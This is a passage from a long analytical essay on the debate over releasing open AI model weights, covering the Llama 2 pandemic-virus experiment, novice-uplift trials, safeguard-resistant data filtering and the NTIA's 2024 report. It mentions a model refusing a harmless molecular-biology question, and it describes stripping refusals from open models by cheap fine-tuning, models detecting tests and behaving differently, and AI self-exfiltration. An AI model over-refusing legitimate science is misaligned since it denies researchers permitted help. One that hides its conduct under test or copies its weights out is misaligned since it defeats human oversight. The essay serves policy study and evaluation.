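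Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was among those who publicly rejected the claim, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that researchers don't understand how neural networks work. The website belongs to safety advocates, who have reason to embarrass a16z, but two people on the other side conceded that the claim was false. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't much care about the issue. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had told a Senate forum the same thing, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The page reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

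More than a year after the letter, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still set out what the field couldn't do. One co-author was Nanda, who described his team's job in an interview with 80,000 Hours as trying to understand "mysterious black boxes". Another was Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who has spent years publishing open models, so a supporter of open weights could still know that the claim was false.

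Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument, that if models are black boxes, researchers need the weights to look inside. It made part of this argument in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the House of Lords, which warned that without open models academics would be unable to take any meaningful part in developing large models. The argument would have been stronger if the firm had admitted that the black-box problem was unsolved.

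### The protest at Meta's office

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop publishing model weights. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". The organiser, Holly Elmore, called the releases "irreversible proliferation" and wanted governments to make companies show that AI is safe before selling it, as they must with medicines and aircraft. Peter Park, an MIT researcher who supported the protest, spoke mainly about nonconsensual pornography, fraud and propaganda. The protest combined fears of catastrophe with fears of more ordinary misuse. These don't need the same policy, because Llama 2 could already help people commit fraud, but nobody thought it could end the world.

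Other people worried about AI objected to Elmore's protest against Meta. The most popular reply to her announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* (Elmore, 2023), came from Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Ngo expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He advised Elmore to protest against Meta's policy for future models, because calling harmless models unsafe would discredit later warnings about dangerous ones. Elmore answered that the current models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be worse.

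Matthew Barnett planned to attend the protest despite being "vaguely against" stopping AI development. He didn't think Llama was dangerous yet, but expected continued releases would eventually help terrorists, and that one biological attack could wipe out all the good that openness had done. Another commenter thought the protesters had picked the wrong company, because the three leading laboratories were trying to build godlike AI as fast as they could while talking about safety, whereas Meta dismissed the risk but lagged behind.

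The protesters also accused Meta of misusing the term "open source". Ngo found this odd because they wanted Meta to be less open. Elmore later dropped the point as too confusing.

Among people who took AI catastrophe seriously, one wanted releases to stop, another welcomed the existing ones, and a third would join a protest against publishing weights but not one against building the models. Forum commenters are a self-selected group, but these people mostly agreed about where the technology was heading and disagreed about when release becomes dangerous and what to say until then.

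### Khosla against Andreessen

Investors who wanted faster progress split as well. On 2 March 2024 Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, defended the company against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its founding promises, including openness. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Khosla asked. He wrote that AI mattered even more for national security because the US was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

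Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally to show where Khosla's reasoning led, as Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*. If AI were like the bomb, Andreessen argued, OpenAI would need vetted staff, constant surveillance and armed guards, but its security resembled Swiss cheese. He assumed that China was downloading everything from American laboratories each night and concluded, without meaning it seriously, that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. He called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

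The joke does expose a gap in Khosla's position, because withholding weights from the public won't stop China if China can steal them. Khosla accepted this and agreed that the government should help the leading companies with security and require them to take the help. But Andreessen offered no evidence of the nightly downloads, and weak security is a reason to improve security before it is a reason to publish the weights.

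Khosla doesn't fit the usual camps because he opposed both open weights and slowing advanced AI down. He considered hostile states a far greater danger than the technology. When LeCun joined the debate, he distinguished between two kinds of opponents, writing that some people who lobby against open source invoke military and economic security while others invoke "the fantasy of existential risk". Andreessen and Khosla both wanted America to build AI quickly and beat China, but they disagreed about releasing weights. Andreessen Horowitz also warned about China in its evidence to the House of Lords, but did so to argue against heavy regulation.

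A simpler explanation is that Khosla had a financial interest. His firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, and restrictions on open models would have helped OpenAI. But he didn't invent his concern about China for the exchange. He had warned of a "techno-economic war" beforehand and was still doing so in March 2026, as Gordon (2026) reported in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*. Both motives would have led him to favor restrictions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

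### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* was partly a response to Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology has made life enormously better and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought could replace humans as the dominant species and might kill everyone.

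Buterin's alternative was "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, among other things. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as better vaccines, air filtration and secure software, rather than speed up everything. He thought defence would win only if people deliberately built the technology for it, whereas Zuckerberg had assumed that the stronger side would use AI to restrain the weaker.

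He was equally wary of the two obvious ways to govern AI. He did not trust anyone with as much power as a single international laboratory would hold. He liked the accelerationists' idea of having many competing AIs, but trying to keep Ethereum decentralised had taught him that such a balance tends to collapse.

In May 2024 Buterin applied this to open models. He opposed rushing towards superintelligence and building gigantic data centres for it, but he supported open models that run on people's own computers, because they protect against a future in which a few companies read and filter most human thought on their servers. He wanted regulators to leave small models alone and be careful with large ones, and feared that rules for large models would gradually extend to all models.

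Most of Meta's releases were welcome by that standard. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, released two months later, was not small in this sense, because even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 200 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Buterin's rule relies on size, which is a poor measure of what a model can do, as the first Llama had already shown.

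## The 2023 experiment on Llama 2 and pandemic viruses

Whether future misuse of AI will resemble fraud or a pandemic depends partly on how much a language model can help an untrained person obtain a dangerous virus. In October 2023, three months after Meta published Llama 2, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment on the model. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The argument that followed was largely about the experiment's lack of a control group that had only the internet.

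### The experiment

The team expected developers to build models that knew far more than Llama 2 and reliably refused to help with weapons, and they wanted to know what would happen if the weights of such a model were public. Llama 2's refusals were imperfect, so the team told participants to make their pretended evil intentions as obvious as possible. Llama 2 nearly always refuses users who say they are planning bioterrorism, so it could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

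Seventeen people from the Boston area took part, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in biology who didn't specialise in viruses. They had one to three hours to work out how someone could obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The team chose this virus because most people have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably fail to spread today.

Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 side by side and could also search the web. "Base" was Meta's chat version. "Spicy" had been altered by other developers to answer everything, and the team had trained it further on published research about viruses. Base refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more useful.

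The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of what a person would need to know for each of several possible routes to the virus. Nobody obtained everything needed for even one route, though one participant came very close. The models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of people's time. In the team's own tests, Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour, but only if the user recognised the wrong answers.

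Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would let more people obtain pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards. Altering Llama 2 to answer everything had cost $200, compared with the millions of dollars spent training it. They wrote that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future ones would.

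The experiment supports the claim about safeguards, since someone had removed Llama 2's refusals and the altered model did answer. It gives little support to the claim that the answers made an attack more likely. There was no comparison group with only a search engine, and such a group might have filled in as much of the checklist or very little, so the results don't show whether Spicy added nothing to the danger or a lot. The team anticipated this objection, replying that language models make information easier to use and that people are more willing to try what looks feasible. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't measure how much easier the models made it without a comparison group.

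The team proposed a milder policy than a ban. Developers who publish a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, would be liable if the model helped cause a catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, whoever misused it. They would also have to buy insurance. Insurers would charge a lot for a model with dangerous abilities and little or nothing for one that couldn't feasibly help cause a catastrophe.

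### 1a3orn's critique

The writer 1a3orn had already been checking the evidence behind *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper that argued some future models would be too dangerous to publish. The resulting LessWrong post, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), included the Llama 2 experiment as an additional case.

1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons should show that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn reasoned that if ignorance makes up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, an AI tutor can remove only 0.1 percent of that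 difficulty.

This arithmetic is too simple, because an attacker has to get past every obstacle, and the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose one plotter in ten can work out what to do, and one in a hundred of those can then do it, so that one in a thousand succeeds. A perfect tutor who removed only the smaller obstacle would raise that to one in a hundred, or ten times as many successful attacks. But 1a3orn was right that somebody has to find out what the obstacles are.

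1a3orn followed the policy paper's references on biological weapons and found no published comparison between AI and the internet. The paper twice cited an earlier exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics, which also had no comparison group. That exercise came from the MIT group of Kevin Esvelt, the senior researcher on the Llama 2 experiment. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts. It reported that AI without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, that the effect was probably small, and that the danger might become real within two to three years. Anthropic didn't publish the data, and it had a commercial interest in the warning because it sells closed models.

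The missing comparison was also 1a3orn's main complaint about the Llama 2 experiment. 1a3orn imagined a world where web search first appeared in 2020, and rewrote the team's defence of its results as a warning about Google. The argument worked just as well, though few people would ban search engines because of it. 1a3orn also noticed that the team had revised its paper on 1 November. Critics had complained that the extra training on virus research made the model look dangerous when the information came from published papers. In the new version, the team stated that this training had made no appreciable difference, but included no experiment to support the claim.

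1a3orn's suspicions about money are less convincing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, had paid for the experiment and funded several of the organisations 1a3orn criticised. 1a3orn thought it might have funded the work to get citations for a policy it already favoured, but also offered an innocent explanation. One commenter, who worked for an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project that the grant-maker had asked for. The commenter also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons.

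Replying in the comments, one of the experiment's authors conceded that a comparison with web search would have made the study more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one and decided against it. The author agreed that the paper didn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but maintained that a language model is useful mainly as a cheap expert who can answer the questions a beginner in a laboratory would otherwise ask a senior student. The author asked whether the sceptics would bet that such models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

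1a3orn answered that closed models also respond to innocent-sounding laboratory questions, so a rule about open weights would leave that danger in place. This is a serious objection to treating open models as a special case. The author's partial answer was that companies could check their customers' identities and filter what closed models reveal about dangerous viruses, and neither measure works on a downloaded copy.

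They also disagreed about the insurance proposal. 1a3orn thought it amounted to a ban, and that a similar rule for free software in 1995 would have prevented almost all of it. Another commenter found the idea reasonable because cover would be cheap if the risk was low, which assumes insurers can price an event that has never happened.

A SecureBio employee pointed out that researchers may have evidence too dangerous to publish, a problem that better experiments can't fully solve. The employee admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in everything they do publish, and suggested that they pay trusted opponents to work with them.

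### Current models or future ones

People disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. One commenter complained that the open-source and e/acc communities kept refuting a claim about current models that nobody serious was making. Someone else objected that just that week, a researcher on the Llama 2 experiment had said the model's release had harmed everyone on Earth. A member of the AI safety community pointed out that they had publicly disputed that remark.

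Seger and colleagues had not been clear about this either. They said in a footnote that they weren't claiming existing models were too risky or making a prediction about the next generation. But elsewhere they advised readers to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to cause specific extreme harms. 1a3orn pointed out the inconsistency, but admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models.

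Several people conceded points that weakened their own side's case. A commenter who favoured open source called it "ultimately a losing argument" to say that AI is no use for making biological weapons, since AI was becoming useful for so many other things. One of Seger's co-authors accepted that the criticism of the paper's evidence on biology was valid. A safety-minded commenter agreed that research on the subject looked more like advocacy than science, but denied that it vastly misrepresented the evidence. Many of them thought a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous, but they disagreed about when that would happen and who should have to prove it. This fits the issue-specific reading better than a reading based on two opposing camps. However, the comments came from LessWrong, so they are weaker evidence of what committed accelerationists think.

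### Two ways to judge a release

Seger and colleagues thought open release had done much more good than harm so far. They worried about "highly capable" models, which they defined as models that do well across a broad range of mental tasks, often matching or exceeding people. They argued that openness favours defenders when the software is ordinary, but would probably favour attackers when it is a highly capable model. This is partly because attackers can add new abilities to the model and researchers need a long time to understand a fault in it.

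They therefore expected some models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They said developers should assess what a model could do after fine-tuning, and consider publishing in stages or giving access only to researchers and auditors. They also said governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through licensing or liability if necessary.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps for assessing marginal risk to seven studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and judged six of the studies incomplete. The Llama 2 experiment fully satisfied only one step, naming the threat. It partly covered existing defences but left out controls on buying the necessary materials. The reviewers found no analysis of what terrorists could do without AI, no evidence of the risk that open models add, no evidence that the proposed remedies would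 work, and no discussion of the study's assumptions. They also found no evidence of added risk in Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks.

Using this procedure, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had already added considerable risk, because people were using them to make fake sexual pictures of real individuals. They rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low at the time. They also cited two studies that did compare language models with the internet, neither of which had found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but that it wasn't enough to show added risk.

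The two approaches are compatible, and their authors were in touch. Seger and colleagues thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of GitHub for comments, and both later helped write the Kapoor paper. The approaches differ over what to do while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to consider further restrictions once research had shown that the added risk was large enough. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model first and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits, since nobody can recall a model after its release. Waiting for proof would do much more harm if a dangerous model were released before the proof arrived.

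Seger and colleagues' approach suits an irreversible decision better, but it needs a way to tell when a model has become too capable. They left that to future standards. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues still found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish an advanced model's weights.

### What models and novices can do now

The prediction that models would gain expert knowledge has held up. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory experiments on viruses. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight model for programming scored about as well on the test as human experts, and other open models did at least as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the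 company's open-weight model Beam among the top performers on the test's text-only questions. Open models that are "highly capable" in Seger and colleagues' sense seem to exist now, at least in this field.

Open models can also be good enough to replace closed ones for legitimate work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models one harmless question about preparing patient samples, and a colleague graded the answers. Two Chinese open models scored 85 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one judge prove little about which model is best, but the refusal shows that safeguards can keep scientists from getting help with legitimate work.

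A model's test scores don't show that a beginner can use its advice. Two later studies included the internet-only group that the 2023 experiment lacked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

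Results from a laboratory trial were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked without guidance on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

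With only nine successes, the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. People with AI did get further, completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps at higher rates than people without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the range around that estimate also included no effect.

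Nearly everyone failed with or without AI, which supports 1a3orn's insistence on finding out what actually stops people. The result also counts against the early end of Anthropic's forecast, at least for novices, because the trial took place two years later and included Anthropic's models.

But bad advice from the models may have held the participants back more than poor laboratory skills. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 do better. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection anyway, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory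 skills. SecureBio's staff have long believed in this danger, and better advice may not be enough for a novice to succeed. Still, their findings are a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as reassurance about later models.

So the claim that future models would contain enough knowledge has held up, but it remains unproven that they would give many more people the ability to obtain a pandemic virus. The political fears of 2023 have proved less accurate. One commenter on 1a3orn's post thought it quite possible that within two years governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, because of biological risk. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for advanced open-weight models.

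### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Gopal and colleagues' warning about safeguards still applies to trained refusals. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and helps with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, but anyone who fine-tunes the published model can change those figures. To study this risk, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open model for harmful uses and measured the result, as it describes in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025).

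The developer of a closed model can back up the model's own refusals with separate filters, whereas a developer who releases a model's weights can publish a filter with them but can't make anyone use it. When SecureBio tested an early version of a closed OpenAI model with the company's separate filters switched off, the model rarely refused a set of dangerous biological requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every version with the full safeguards did refuse them, and that OpenAI fixed the weakness after learning of it.

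In 2023, a commenter on 1a3orn's post suggested, as an alternative, that developers leave the most dangerous scientific material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals would not give users access to it. Putting the knowledge back would take expertise, sensitive documents and a lot of computing power, and a group with all that could probably hire a specialist instead.

In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, tested this idea in a paper called *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with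 earlier safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Gopal and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in writing that no safeguard, however robust, would make a difference once the weights were public. Filtering can make misuse considerably harder. But Casper and colleagues warned that a filtered model can still get the missing information from a source such as a search tool, and they recommended combining filtering with other defences. Many of those defences are available only to a developer that keeps control of its model.

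Filtering a language model also does not cover the other software it can operate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that most AI tools for designing biological molecules are open-source and have no safeguards. Richard Moulange, one of Seger's co-authors in 2023, told Transformer that people will soon send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run a set of these tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

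## The US government's 2024 report on open-weight models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had one clause about open weights, Section 4.6. It required the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society about advanced models with widely available weights, and then send the president a report on their risks and benefits, with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises presidents on telecommunications and the internet, did this work. The clause restricted nothing, but Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) later cited the order's approach to open source as an example of regulatory capture.

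The clause applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of weights that are trained on broad data, are useful for many purposes, and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks, which covered both misuse and loss of control: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

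NTIA asked for comments in February 2024. NTIA (2024) reports 332 written responses, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362. Meta, OpenAI, a16z and Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute all responded to the same request in the same few weeks, which makes the comments a better record of positions than scattered interviews and forum posts. But respondents chose to write, so their views may not be representative, and companies knew that regulators and competitors would read what they sent.

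### Positions in the comments

In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the safety advocates at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did not oppose open weights as such or ask the government to stop the releases. MIRI thought current systems probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it saw outside safety research as an important reason to make them more open. It mainly wanted to set a precedent that developers of later models should publish the weights only if they were confident that doing so would cause no significant harm.

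MIRI doubted that anyone could have that confidence about a much stronger model. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and later tests can miss abilities that users bring out with new prompts, extra software or fine-tuning. A model may also detect a test and behave differently. MIRI also worried about "self-exfiltration", in which an AI copies its own weights somewhere nobody can monitor it. The largest companies might eventually learn to prevent this, but smaller or more careless groups running a downloaded copy probably wouldn't take the same precautions.

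This is one of the few arguments that connect open weights directly with loss of control. A model doesn't have to steal its own weights if they are already public, so the danger must come from someone running it without the means to contain it. MIRI gave no example and accepted that current models probably couldn't do such a thing.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, made two recommendations in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). It called for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI might arrive, and for the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second recommendation would affect an existing model only if officials judged it to be high-risk.

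OpenAI sold access to closed models and stood to gain from restrictions on open ones, but it didn't ask for a ban. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models. It recalled that in 2019 it had first published only a small version of GPT-2, seen no significant misuse, and then released the full weights. It kept the stronger GPT-3 on its own servers, partly because that seemed safer and partly because selling access paid for its research.

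OpenAI wrote that even its most capable current models were not especially risky. For models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, it wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks and reduce any high ones before release, whether or not the weights were open. It would have exempted cheaper models from these assessments, which could use up much of a small developer's budget. It said that anyone assessing an open model should try fine-tuning it for harm, as an attacker would. If the model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could warn operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it widely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until it is fixed. OpenAI thus did not object to current releases or to future ones in general, though its rule could delay or block some of them.

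OpenAI's best evidence for closed models was that it had worked with Microsoft to catch state-backed hackers using its models and disrupt their operations. It couldn't have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA later concluded from the same case that hostile governments may use closed models even when open ones are available.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a similar position on biology. It wanted the government to have export controls on open models ready, but did not yet propose imposing them. Its example was Evo, a model with seven billion weights that works with DNA and proteins. Evo's developers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of its release someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of one group of these viruses. The case showed how easily others can undo a developer's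 precaution, though it was not evidence that anyone had built a weapon, since that group is not known to cause disease.

Other commenters opposed restricting existing or future models without better evidence. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton, including some of Kapoor's collaborators on the marginal risk paper, asked NTIA to base its policy on marginal risk. They thought open models would increase competition among companies that build products with models, but probably not among those that supply chips and computing power. MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, had developers of both open and closed models in its safety group. It wanted to preserve open release because people who design safety tests need models they can examine fully.

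Meta wanted common standards for assessing risk and argued that wide use of American open models served the national interest. According to the Open Source Initiative, a16z warned NTIA about general claims that open models are dangerous, especially when they come from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. a16z also argued that if much of the economy relied on a few closed models, a flaw in one could cause damage throughout the economy at once. Databricks, which sells data and AI software and publishes models, went furthest, writing that the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level" and put the legal duties on companies that use models in risky ways. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared restrictions on open models to past attempts to control encryption and expected them to make the US less competitive without reducing the risk.

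The comments count against the idea of two opposed camps, but mostly because of the safety advocates. MIRI is as committed to preventing an AI catastrophe as any organisation, and its view of a release depended on what the model could do. The positions of a16z and Databricks varied much less with the strength of the model. Both positions also matched the firms' business interests, so they are weak evidence of what the firms believed about safety. OpenAI's comment is somewhat better evidence because the company asked for less than its interests might suggest, although openly asking the government to outlaw competitors' products would have invited a backlash.

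### How NTIA weighed the risks and benefits

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) adopts marginal risk as its test. A risk counts only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models and from models already on the internet. The last condition makes sense because no rule can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. But it also means that every release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so small increases in risk can add up. NTIA partly guarded against this by adding that one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

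The size limit in the order's definition caused a bigger problem. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion weights as outside its scope, but the best evidence of harm came from these smaller models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator with 860 million weights, can produce sexual images of children, and apps built on such models make fake nude pictures of real people. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of such images, although a closed model produced the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. A law that used the order's definition would not have covered the models that caused the clearest harm. NTIA recognised that size was a poor guide, noting that the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several tests.

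NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than the internet did. This was too confident, because NTIA called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear in the same chapter, and finding no significant effect doesn't show that there is none. NTIA was more careful about later models, which it thought might be dangerous if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data. It also shared 1a3orn's view that knowledge may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon.

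The evidence on computer crime was mixed. NTIA cited a security company's report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help write a tool for stealing employees' login details. No such case had been documented in the weeks after the first Llama leaked. NTIA expected phishing and similar tricks to account for the largest near-term increase in computer crime. Open models also help defenders who can't send sensitive data to another company, and a model that finds software flaws can be used to fix them.

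NTIA didn't know whether free American models would, on balance, help or hurt the United States in its competition with China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's development of military AI, and a free American model lets a Chinese laboratory skip much of the computing those chips would do. But if the best free models were American, developers in other countries might build on them instead of on a rival's.

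The report was more sceptical than Meta or a16z that open models increase competition. Open models help start-ups that want to build a product without paying to train a model, but they do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that control the computing power. NTIA warned that a market full of free models could look more competitive than it is. Giving a model away can also strengthen a large company, as Zuckerberg expected Llama to do for Meta.

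The main government study of open weights barely examined loss of control, the danger that many safety advocates fear most. The order had named it as one of three example dangers, but NTIA dealt with it mainly in an endnote. There, NTIA called the risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents couldn't yet carry out complex tasks by themselves. It acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and give it more freedom than its developer intended, but said the field was too young for it to say more. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024.

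### Three options and a worked example

One of the three policies NTIA considered was restricting the release of weights, for example by banning some releases, requiring licences or making developers widen access in stages. This might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but it would hamper safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects weights as speech. NTIA thought courts would be more likely to accept a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, than one based on what it expresses.

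The government could instead accept or promote openness, perhaps with subsidies. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would leave officials less able to understand and respond to new risks. NTIA chose the remaining option of leaving open models unrestricted for now and watching them closely. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be justified.

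NTIA divided the watching into three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support research and encourage audits of both open and closed models, making the audits compulsory where that was appropriate and legal. It would also decide which models needed testing before anyone published their weights. For each danger, officials would choose measurable warning signs and set a threshold for each sign.
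2. **Evaluate the evidence.** Officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones.
3. **Act.** If a model crossed a threshold, the possible responses ranged from a ban on release to measures that leave the model alone, such as controls on laboratory materials or better filters for fraudulent email.

An appendix shows how this could work for a model that helps people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much education a person needs to use the model this way and how hard it is to buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could do it with supplies from a specialist seller that faced no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and the seller was already lightly regulated, they could choose not to act. If an average person could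 do it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the suggested response was to restrict the models.

NTIA offered this only as an illustration, and real thresholds would have been much harder to agree on. But the example shows that the government was willing in principle to restrict open weights under verifiable conditions.

The report recommended no restrictions, which supporters of openness could welcome. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, called that recommendation "an important policy landmark" and said NTIA had found that many of the arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. But NTIA was equally unwilling to rule restrictions out, and safety advocates could welcome its call for audits, pre-release testing and the power to intervene later. The monitoring it proposed was also close to the first of the Center for AI Policy's two recommendations.

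The compromise left the main disagreement unresolved. MIRI wanted developers to hold a powerful model back until they could be confident it was safe. NTIA wanted the government to leave a model alone until there was "significant evidence of risk". Both rules lead to the same decision for a harmless model, but they differ when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, which MIRI expected to be the usual situation with powerful ones. Seger and colleagues had earlier disagreed with Kapoor and colleagues about the same burden of proof.

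### Waiting for evidence when release is permanent

Waiting for evidence of danger before restricting open models seems to fail if nobody can withdraw a model after its release, because everyone who wants a copy will have one by the time the model proves dangerous. NTIA accepted much of this argument, warning that the evidence needed to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models.

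NTIA proposed monitoring closed models. The strongest closed models usually gain an ability months or years before open models do, so officials can test them to learn what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway". If a closed model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the government could restrict open models with that ability before anyone published one.

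This works only if the government can act before open developers catch up. Suppose officials need three months to find a dangerous ability in a closed model and another year to bring in a rule. The rule would arrive three months before open models have the ability if they are 18 months behind, but seven months after if they are eight months behind.

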